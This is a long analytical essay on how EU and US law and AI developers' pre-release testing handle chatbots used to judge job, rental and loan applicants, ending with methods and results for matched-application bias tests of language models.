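The credit entry covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or produce a credit score, except those used to detect fraud. A chatbot might be most useful for reading a small business's plan and accounts, but the entry has a gap there. Under the draft, it does not cover software for assessing companies, even if the owner personally backs the loan. Nor does it cover a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A lender could openly declare either use without making the system high-risk.

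The Commission describes the list as exhaustive, and it has no entry for private tenancy. One entry covers social housing decisions made by public authorities or on their behalf. Private renting can be covered only through the credit entry, which under the draft includes scores that determine access to housing. The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations, so the entry probably covers software that predicts whether a tenant will pay the rent, but probably not software that predicts whether a tenant will be quiet or stay for several years.

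A letting agent's chatbot could combine all of these in one score. The draft treats a system intended to produce credit scores for access to housing as high-risk, whatever other purposes it has, so the combined score would probably be covered if someone declared that use. A landlord who checks the finances by hand and uses the chatbot only to judge references and rental history would have a good argument that the entry doesn't apply. The woman who lost points for living with her parents could be rejected in either case.

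### Whether a developer can exclude these uses

The developer of a general chatbot can forbid its use in hiring. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class.

In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) argued that whether a general-purpose system counts as high-risk depends on the purposes its provider has chosen. If none of these is high-risk, the high-risk duties don't apply, even if people could use the system for a listed high-risk purpose. A provider could therefore leave such uses out of its stated purposes and prohibit them in its terms. Hermanns and colleagues pointed out that this has a commercial drawback, because a chatbot is less useful to customers if they may not use it for recruitment.

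The wording of the Act supports this reading. The definition of intended purpose refers to what the provider intends and specifies, and Article 25 mentions general-purpose systems that nobody has classified as high-risk, so the legislators must have expected some of them to remain outside the class. There is also a practical argument. A chatbot can mark exams, assess asylum claims, evaluate borrowers and sort CVs, and preparing it for every use in Annex III could be an enormous task for a developer that wanted to sell a writing assistant.

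The objection is that the provider can choose which rules apply to it. It can state that its model is not for recruitment, still sell recruiters the same subscription as everyone else, and leave the testing to them. Hermanns and colleagues acknowledged that this could let companies get around the high-risk rules.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, published on May 19, 2026, makes that harder. It counts high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit or exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. If a developer prohibited hiring decisions in its terms but advertised a sample prompt for ranking CVs, the ban would not keep the chatbot out of the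 high-risk class.

Gardhouse and colleagues thought it was unsettled whether a provider's description of its purpose was sufficient, and welcomed the draft's clarity. The Commission's position has a good textual argument behind it, because the definition of intended purpose includes sales materials and statements as well as instructions. A company that advertises a chatbot for "any task at work" has arguably included recruitment in its intended purpose. Paragraph 12 also puts the duty to test on the company that built the product and can afford to test it.

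The case against paragraph 12 of the draft is strongest where a developer has said nothing about hiring. The paragraph would treat that silence, combined with a broad description of the system, as a declaration of the use, partly because the use is foreseeable. But the Act uses foreseeability to define misuse, and the same draft says that misuse is outside the intended purpose. The draft also says that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose doesn't include a listed use. A court could, but need not, reconcile these statements by treating a broad description as a choice to include every use it covers.

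The rule against mixed messages therefore seems more secure than the rule about silence. A developer could satisfy both by clearly excluding hiring, tenant selection and lending in all its materials. Paragraph 12 covers how the provider presents the system and does not require the chatbot to refuse such requests. A recruiter could still use the chatbot to rank applicants, and the developer would have had no duty under the high-risk rules to test how it ranks them.

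The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

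### When the deployer becomes the provider

If a developer has successfully excluded hiring from a system's intended purpose, Article 25(1)(c) can transfer the provider's duties to a deployer who changes that purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended text. A recruitment agency that sorted CVs with a chatbot could then have to meet requirements designed for a software company: technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment that the chatbot met the Act's requirements.

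Typing a prompt may not modify a system's intended purpose, because the developer's manual and advertising define that purpose and they stay the same. Hermanns and colleagues assume that a deployer who uses a system for a different purpose becomes a provider, which makes sense if Article 25 is meant to prevent evasion. A narrower reading would require something more lasting, such as a company adopting the chatbot as its screening tool and writing instructions for staff. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The think tank CERRE also warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to determine.

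Shadow use also makes it unclear who the deployer is, because the Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation using a system "under its authority". If an employee secretly sorts applicants with a chatbot on a personal account, the employer has authorised neither the chatbot nor the task. The employee is working, so the exemption for personal, non-professional activity doesn't apply. Either of them might be the deployer, but the employer doesn't know there is anything to assess, and the employee is unlikely to commission a formal assessment. A private landlord with one flat might argue that letting it is not a professional activity at all.

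Even a willing agency would struggle to comply. Hermanns and colleagues doubt that a deployer in this position could meet the requirements on training data, because only the developer has that data. The 2026 amendments partly address this by requiring the developer, as the original provider, to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can therefore use the same exclusion to stay out of the high-risk class and to avoid helping an agency that ends up in it.

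If paragraph 12 applies, the chatbot is already high-risk, so a recruiter's prompt can't make it high-risk and Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply. The developer remains the provider and has to do the testing, while the agency has the lighter duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions and overseeing the system's use. Whether a large AI company or a six-person agency has to test the model could therefore depend on a few disputed sentences in the developer's materials.

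Neither of them does yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the areas affected. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

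The Omnibus removed one obstacle to voluntary testing. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a tester may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. Providers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A chatbot's developer may use this legal basis to test for bias in hiring, but is not obliged by it to do so.

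### New York City's audit law

Whether New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies depends on how an employer uses a tool, so the developer doesn't have to declare anything. An employer may use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

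The tool must produce a score, classification or recommendation that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The recruiter who asked ChatGPT for a percentage match and called it "a helpful tip" would probably need no audit if she gave more weight to experience. She might not know how much the number influenced her, and an inspector would find it even harder to tell.

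Compliance appears to have been low. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so these counts don't show that all the others broke the law. An employer with no report might use no such tool, might have concluded that people made the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law.

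In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied on complaints to find violations but had received only two about such tools in two years. If a recruiter sorts applicants with a private ChatGPT account, the applicants are unlikely to complain, because they would first have to know about it.

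### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado's new law applies when a system's output materially influences a decision, and it exempts plain summaries for human review. This test suits chatbots better than one based on what the developer advertised. But it still relies on someone at the agency noticing that a paragraph with "concerns flagged" has become part of a regulated decision.

The state's original AI Act, passed in 2024 and later replaced by the new law, excluded programs that answer questions in natural language if their acceptable use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion did not apply if the program made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. This sensibly left ordinary chatbot use alone, but applying the rule depended on the same unrecorded facts about what a user had asked and how much the answer influenced the decision.

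Illinois changed its civil rights law so that, since January 1, 2026, employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has a discriminatory effect. They must also notify people when they use AI for these purposes. The law's definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, so an employer whose recruiter secretly uses ChatGPT can break the law without knowing it. But the law doesn't require a bias audit before AI is used.

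California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover computer systems that make or facilitate decisions about jobs, and they too have no exemption for general chatbots. They don't require bias testing, but they make evidence of it, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. That gives an employer a reason to test any tool it knows about. It also has a reason to find out what its recruiters are doing, because not knowing is poor evidence that it tried to prevent discrimination.

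California's privacy regulations cover housing and lending as well as jobs. Businesses that already use automated technology for such decisions must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules require larger businesses to assess the risks and notify people, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A property manager who has a chatbot choose five of 40 applicants and then seriously considers those five could claim that a human made the decision, at least about those five.

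### Laws that apply whatever the tool

Discrimination law doesn't depend on a declared purpose. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employers with at least 15 staff, the Fair Housing Act covers most landlords, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders. An employer who rejects people because of their race is liable whether the shortlist came from a manager, a screening product or a chatbot. Title VII also prohibits some practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify them. The Supreme Court recognised similar claims, known as disparate impact claims, under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

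These laws mainly bind the decision-maker, and it is less clear when they apply to a developer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The argument was that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. That argument would be harder to make against a developer that offered a general chatbot, had no contract to screen anyone, and had forbidden its customers to use the chatbot for screening.

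Title VII doesn't generally require an employer to test a tool before using it, though the risk of liability is a good reason to do so. A claim usually starts with someone who has already been turned down for a job and suspects discrimination. To prove disparate impact, that person normally has to identify the practice responsible and show its effect on a group. If a recruiter used a private account and wrote a slightly different prompt for each vacancy, there may be no consistent practice to identify and no record of who lost out.

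Credit law gives rejected applicants somewhat more information. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulations don't count failing to reach a qualifying score as a sufficient reason, so if a loan officer's chatbot returned only the number 58, the lender would need to work out why. The officer could ask the chatbot for reasons, but it might produce plausible ones that had nothing to do with the score, and the law doesn't require anyone to test whether the reasons explain the score.

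If a lender or landlord rejects someone because of a report from a credit bureau or tenant-screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice naming that company. If a letting agent feeds the report into a chatbot, the applicant should learn about the report but not necessarily about the chatbot. If the agent uses only the applicant's own payslips and references, there is usually no such report, so the Act requires no notice.

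The federal government has meanwhile retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the equal credit regulations. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants themselves can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. But without an agency to demand the employer's records first, they may have to sue before they can find out whether anyone used a chatbot.

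## What developers foresee and test before release

A developer that foresees its model being used to judge job applicants can test how it does so, even if no law requires the test and no customer has mentioned hiring. The large developers foresaw this use years ago. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude on questions about job offers, rental applications and loans. All of them worked at Anthropic, which builds Claude and did not permit customers to automate such decisions with it. A year later, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, mentioned that company's ban on high-stakes automated decisions. Yet system cards, the reports developers publish about how they tested new models, contain little evidence that tests like Anthropic's became routine.

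### Listing the uses in advance

Developers can foresee uses of a model by asking people with different jobs how it might be used. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) described a procedure for this in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They hoped the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would adopt it in its voluntary guidance on AI risk. They were mainly worried about catastrophes, but the procedure also works for smaller harms. Staff from product development, policy, ethics, marketing and sales brainstorm possible uses, read industry publications and look at how people use competitors' systems. They include uses that the company doesn't plan to pursue but customers might attempt. A letting agent sorting applicants with a chatbot would be one such use. The company then considers a risk assessment for each plausible use and repeats the exercise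 at least once a year.

The obvious weakness is that people at a software company may know very little about letting flats. Barrett and colleagues suggest that companies consider including outsiders, which seems essential for these uses. A recruiter, a letting agent and a loan officer could probably describe in an afternoon most of the shortcuts their colleagues would be tempted to take.

A developer can also start from the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which describes the tasks in hundreds of occupations. The developer could mark each task in which someone reads about a person and then makes a judgement, such as selecting job applicants or assessing a borrower's finances. But this method misses people who make these decisions outside those occupations, such as a landlord with one flat or a café owner who hires a waiter twice a year.

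The quickest way to list possible uses is to ask a language model. Tamkin and colleagues gave one a few examples of financial, legal, professional and educational decisions and asked for more. They fed its answers back to it and asked again until they had 96 topics. They then used another prompt to turn each topic into a question that somebody might ask about a particular person. A developer could also ask the model who else the decision affects, such as a tenant's children or the applicants who lose out. The team acknowledged that relying on a model to write the list may have biased which uses they considered. Such a list may miss undeclared uses in particular, because models learn from what people have written, and people don't write much about uses they are hiding from their employer.

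The published list allows a rough check of how complete such a forecast is. The researchers discarded 26 topics and kept 70 questions. In Resume Builder's 2025 survey, managers who used AI for decisions about their staff most often mentioned raises, promotions, layoffs and terminations. None of these is among the 70. The team rejected questions where "yes" was not clearly good for the person concerned, which might explain why layoffs are missing, but not why promotions are. The list includes minting an NFT and judging a figure skating competition, but not cancelling grants, as happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities.

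The 70 questions are also oddly balanced, with nine on credit, where evidence of real use is thinnest, two on job offers, one on a private rental and one on public housing. The researchers wanted variety and did not claim to have predicted how often people would ask each question. But a developer that tested only these 70 decisions would have missed several that people later said they were making with AI.

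A list drawn from real conversations can also have large gaps. At OpenAI, Eloundou and colleagues had a language model sort ChatGPT users' prompts into common tasks, such as creating a résumé. They didn't need a full inventory, and the 66 tasks it found covered about a third of prompts. A letting agent working through 40 applications in an afternoon is doing the kind of uncommon task that could easily be in the other two thirds.

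A developer could measure the completeness of its list of foreseen uses by fixing the list on the day of release and comparing it a year later with a random sample of what people did with the model. The measure would be the share of consequential decisions in the sample that were on the list. The developer could also give more weight to decisions that affected more people, so that missing a use in hiring counted for more than missing one that affected few people.

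### What is hard to foresee

Developers can easily foresee that somebody will ask a chatbot to rank applicants, but they will have much more difficulty foreseeing who will do it, what they will ask and what information they will supply. A recruiter might paste in 300 CVs along with the employer's criteria, a café owner might type four names and a sentence about each, and a landlord might upload a reference that mentions the applicant's divorce. The developer would list all three as "ranking applicants", but a test of one could give a poor idea of what happens in the others.

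The developer can write many versions of a prompt and see whether the result changes. If the model treats older applicants worse in nearly all of them, the developer has good reason to expect the same from a prompt it never thought of. This works less well for the information people supply about applicants, because a tester can only vary details that they know might matter. In the letting example, the chatbot counted a year of living with parents against an applicant. A developer would have missed this if it had described every invented applicant as a continuous renter.

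### Grading answers and testing decisions

Many well-known bias tests grade a model's answers to questions. One, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), consists of short multiple-choice questions, many of which leave out the fact needed to answer them. An invented question in the same style describes a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who both applied for a flat online, and asks which one struggled with the form. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model that picks the 70-year-old has relied on a stereotype.

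In a decision test, the tester gives the model an application and asks for a decision. The tester then changes only the applicant's age and asks again. Usually no decision is objectively correct, so the tester looks for a difference between the two decisions.

A model could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. BBQ rewards a model for declining to guess, but a recruiter who asks for a score from 0 to 100 expects a number. A difference in scores too small for anyone to notice can also matter. If an agency invites everyone who scores at least 70 to a viewing, an applicant who scores 71 under one name and 69 under another loses the viewing because of the name.

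Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, call this gap between fair answers and unfair decisions "masking". They built a decision test for hiring, lending and medical triage, but their results on four models did not show masking in the way they had predicted. The evidence therefore better supports testing decisions directly than concluding that current models have this defect.

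### Anthropic's 70 decisions

Morla and colleagues treat Anthropic's 2023 study as the standard example of a decision test. Deep Ganguli, who co-wrote it, had already led a study that included such a test, on admissions to a law school course. But the 2023 study was far broader, and it gave other researchers a set of questions to reuse.

Each of the 70 questions described a person in about a paragraph and asked for a yes or no. One described a 30-year-old accountant with excellent references and little experience, and asked whether the firm should offer her a job. The researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 135 versions of each question and 9,450 in total. In a second set, they stated the person's age but indicated race and gender only through a name, such as Jalen Washington.

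A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, so the researchers could record how likely the model was to answer "yes" as well as the answer it gave. They converted the probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because differences between probabilities shrink near 0% and 100%. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how far each characteristic moved the log odds, on average and for each question, compared with a white man aged 60. They called this shift the discrimination score.

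A score of zero means no difference. If the white man of 60 has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means the other person has a 73% chance. If he has a 90% chance, the same score means the other person has about 96%. A letting agent asking the same question would see "yes" in most of these cases, whoever the applicant was. The test can therefore detect a leaning that would change few decisions about strong applicants but could matter a great deal for borderline ones.

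The model, Claude 2.0, was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people from each of the four non-white groups than white men. It was less likely to favour people over 60. The racial and gender differences were much smaller when the researchers used names to indicate race and gender, and the difference for names associated with Black people was no longer statistically significant. The age difference remained because both sets of questions stated age as a number.

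The results for race and gender did not follow familiar prejudices, and the researchers could only speculate about why. The people who rated Claude's answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter. Or the model may have generalized too broadly from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism. If the second explanation is right, training a model to give less prejudiced answers could distort its decisions, even as a test that only grades answers might show an improvement.

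The researchers also rewrote the questions in several styles, using bullet points, emotional pleas, sloppy typing and coded hints such as "clean-cut all-American type". Emotional wording made the differences larger and formal bullet points made them smaller, but the overall pattern held. This is good evidence that a tester can learn something useful about Claude 2.0 without knowing the user's exact words. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the model is given different information, because every version described the person in roughly a paragraph, and none included a full CV or a long conversation.

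Adding an instruction to the prompt greatly reduced discrimination. The two most effective instructions told the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal, or asked it to decide as if it had never seen them. They cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, a score that would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The model's decisions still correlated strongly with the original ones, at about 0.92, so it had not started giving everyone the same answer. But these instructions only help if somebody adds them, and a letting agent sorting applications is unlikely to know that they would make a difference.

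The study covers only part of what people ask chatbots to do. Its yes-or-no questions ask the model to make the decision, and the probability behind the answer works rather like a score. They don't ask the model to set criteria, summarise a file or rank several applicants. The researchers also had people rate a sample of the questions for quality, and the average was 4.76 out of 5. This shows that the questions were sensible and well written, but not that anyone would ask them.

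### The user's name and the applicant's name

OpenAI's 2024 study was much larger than Anthropic's and drew on real conversations, but it tested whether ChatGPT treats its own users fairly, not the people they ask it to assess. Because ChatGPT can store a user's name, Eloundou and colleagues replayed the first message of a conversation as though someone else had sent it, perhaps John instead of Mary. Another language model then compared the two replies for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The researchers tested six models on millions of conversations, using names associated with two genders and four racial groups.

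The study found no statistically significant differences in the quality of replies. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of replies to random English prompts. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks like writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some models were also tested before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred replies, and the finished models were roughly 3 to 12 times less biased. People's ratings of the replies matched the language model's well for gender, but less well for race.

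None of this shows how ChatGPT treats an applicant. Suppose a letting agent called Emily asks it to choose five of 40 applicants. OpenAI's method would change the agent's name to Lakisha and compare the two replies, but keep the applicants' names the same. If ChatGPT marked down every applicant with a Black-sounding name by the same amount for both agents, the comparison would show no difference.

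Even if the study had covered applicants, the low average could hide a high rate of harmful stereotypes in decisions about them. If one conversation in 10,000 involved choosing a tenant, and every such conversation contained a harmful stereotype, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. The researchers dealt with this problem for common tasks by reporting results for each one separately, and they would need to do the same for decisions about other people.

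They acknowledged the limits of their study and noted that research on algorithmic fairness had mostly looked at the people a system judges. They suggested that bias linked to users' names might accompany other biases that are harder to measure, but did not test this. They also reasoned that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. That is very likely true of the number of conversations, but a recruiter who pastes in 300 résumés affects 300 applicants in one conversation, so counting conversations understates how many people are at risk.

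OpenAI could adapt the method by changing the names inside the documents that users paste, instead of the users' own names. This would test decisions about third parties using real prompts. The applicants named in the documents never agreed to take part, so the company would have to remove their personal details first.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic published its 70 questions in 2023, so it could have reported a discrimination score for every model since, but its recent system cards suggest that it relies on other tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, is over 200 pages long, and about seven of those pages cover bias and integrity. The three headings in that section are political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. No heading in the card mentions hiring, housing or credit. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 has the same three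 headings for bias and integrity.

BBQ grades answers, and the other two headings concern politics. The card for Fable 5.1 also has a chapter on the model's capabilities, including tests of legal work and other professional tasks, from which a recruiter could learn a good deal about how well Claude does office work. None of the headings suggests a test of whether Claude would rate the same applicant differently under another name.

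OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, has chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. The headings of these chapters don't mention bias, fairness or decisions about applicants.

A small employer or a regulator who looked through the headings for a test of hiring decisions would have found none. The companies could still have run such tests and reported the results under a broader heading or kept them internal.

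Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new card still has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That chapter contained the bias tests in September, but its title doesn't show whether they have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, with headings that include biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The September cards therefore show only what the two companies had published by then, and either may have added a decision test since. Google's practice with Gemini 4 could also differ.

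### Who should run the tests

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving these tests to deployers. An employer knows the job, the criteria and the kind of people who apply, all of which a developer has to invent. Tamkin and colleagues regarded studying decisions in real applications as the gold standard. They also warned that doing well on their test was not enough to justify using a model for high-risk decisions. A busy employer might overlook that warning and treat a good published score as permission to use the model this way.

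Developers may also have legal reasons to be cautious about testing and publishing results. In the EU, technical documentation counts towards a system's intended purpose, so a developer that publishes detailed results for hiring could find it harder to argue that it never meant its chatbot for hiring. A clear statement that the test is not an endorsement, like the one the Anthropic researchers included, should reduce that risk. A poor result could also help a rejected applicant's legal case, which gives a company some incentive not to publish it, or not to run the test.

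When use of a model is undeclared, usually no deployer will test it. A recruiter with a private ChatGPT account won't run thousands of matched applications through the model. The developer can run that test, and only the developer can change the model before anyone's application goes into it.

Models still need to be tested for such uses when the developer bans them. Developers already test for other uses that they forbid, including help with biological weapons. Those harms are far graver, which is a good reason to test for them first. Those tests also have a clearer goal, which is for the model to refuse. With applicants, the developer may be happy for the model to summarise a CV and only want it to treat people alike. This makes a good result harder to define, but the test is just as useful.

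Cost is a weak objection to testing before release. Morla and colleagues say that their benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model to run, and even 9,450 short questions would cost a large developer very little. Deciding what counts as an acceptable result is probably harder. When Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people, the Anthropic researchers declined to say how far to correct this, because people disagree about affirmative action. A developer that published such a score with every model would have to defend it to people on both sides of that disagreement.

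Even so, the developer is in the best position to run a basic test. Testing a model on thousands of plausible applications can reveal a consistent bias, though it can't clear the model for a particular employer. A letting agent with 40 real applications couldn't detect that bias, because no two of them are identical apart from the name. Developers could sensibly start with hiring, where the evidence of use is strongest, and test all five decision roles, since recruiters already use chatbots for more than yes-or-no decisions. Adding tenancy and credit would take little extra work, and the lack of evidence about use in those areas is a poor reason to leave them out.

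## How to test a model's decisions with matched applications

A matched-application test gives the model two versions of an application that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name. If the model's decisions on the two versions consistently differ, that detail must be the cause.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, credit it to a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names drew about 50% more calls from employers than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent roughly 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing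 the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, adapted the method to language models by changing names and pronouns, and found that race and gender had moderate effects on the models' ratings.

Models are easier to test with matched applications than people are. A recruiter who received the same CV twice under different names would notice, but a tester can send a model the two versions in separate conversations, so it has no record of the first when it processes the second.

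### Running the test

The tester starts with a set of base applications, either invented or real with the personal details removed. Many should be borderline, because a model will probably accept an outstanding applicant under any name. Testing a thousand different applications is much better than testing one application a thousand times, which can only show how the model treats that applicant.

The tester then chooses a signal to vary. Stating the applicant's race is the most direct signal, but few real applications do so. Names are more realistic, though a name can also suggest social class or age, so testers use many names for each group. An address or a style of writing can also be a signal. The change must not alter the applicant's qualifications. For example, adding a career break to suggest motherhood would also reduce the applicant's experience, and the tester couldn't tell which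 of the two had affected the decision.

Both versions of the application need the same instructions, answer format and model settings. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the format can matter as much as the applicant's group, so testers shouldn't compare gaps between groups measured with different formats.

Suppose version A of each application has a name common among White Americans and version B a name common among Black Americans. In most pairs the model will make the same decision twice. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only version A gets a "yes", and *c* the number in which only version B does. Then:

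gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The standard error measures how much the gap would vary from one set of applications to another. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

With 1,000 pairs, *b* = 45 and *c* = 25, the gap is 20/1,000, or 2.0 percentage points in favour of White names. The standard error is √(70 − 0.4)/1,000, or 0.83 points, so the interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points. The true bias could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Pairing still makes the estimate much more precise. With 1,000 unrelated applications for each group and about half accepted, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, and a 2-point gap could easily have been chance.

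The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a job advert, the tester should treat each advert as a cluster and calculate the interval by resampling whole adverts.

Testers also need to allow for the number of comparisons they make. Under McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, the example above has a p-value of about 0.02, which means that a model that treated both names alike would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. But if a tester checked 14 unbiased models, there would be a 28% chance that at least one produced such a gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 14 models, the threshold falls to 0.36%, and the 2-point gap is no longer significant.

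That correction is strict, and with dozens of comparisons it can hide real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the tester reports. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

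### When the impact ratio misleads

Auditors often report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a model accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

The ratio can mislead when selection rates are low. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply for a flat, and a letting agent's chatbot picks five of them. The most even shortlist possible has three people of one sex and two of the other, which gives selection rates of 15% and 10%. The ratio is 0.67, so every possible shortlist fails the four-fifths rule. Even with larger numbers, the ratio can mislead. If a model selects ten of 1,000 men and seven of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.7, but the gap is 0.3 percentage points and could easily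 be due to chance.

When selection rates are high, the ratio can hide a serious difference. A model that accepts 99% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.91 and passes, even though it rejects the second group ten times as often. Testers should publish the selection rates and the gap between them with its interval, and treat the ratio as an extra.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

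Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on hiring. They took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of invented applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, output "yes" for only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other four showed no clear gap. The table gives six of the 14 models. Its last column adds *b* and *c* to show how often the two applicants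 in a pair got different answers.

| Model | Released | Said yes to | Gap (White minus Black names) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 points | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 points (not significant) | 11.7% |
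| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 points (not significant) | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 points | 5.9% |

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias first reversed the old pattern and then, in some models, brought it close to neutral. That is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured non-white people in the test by Tamkin and colleagues, at least when the prompt stated their race. Many of the 14 models are also small or cheap, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so a recruiter who subscribes to a leading chatbot may be using something quite different.

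A gap near zero can also hide many arbitrary decisions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted only 13% of applicants, and it gave the two people in a pair different answers 11.7% of the time, almost equally often in each direction. When it accepted an applicant under a White name, it therefore rejected the same applicant under the paired Black name more than two times in five. Black-named applicants as a group lost almost nothing, but many individual results depended on something irrelevant, which might be the name or variation in the model's answers to the same request.

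### Loan applications

For credit, the direction of the bias depends on the signal. One of the older studies, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), used real mortgage applications and found that several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The differences were larger for riskier loans.

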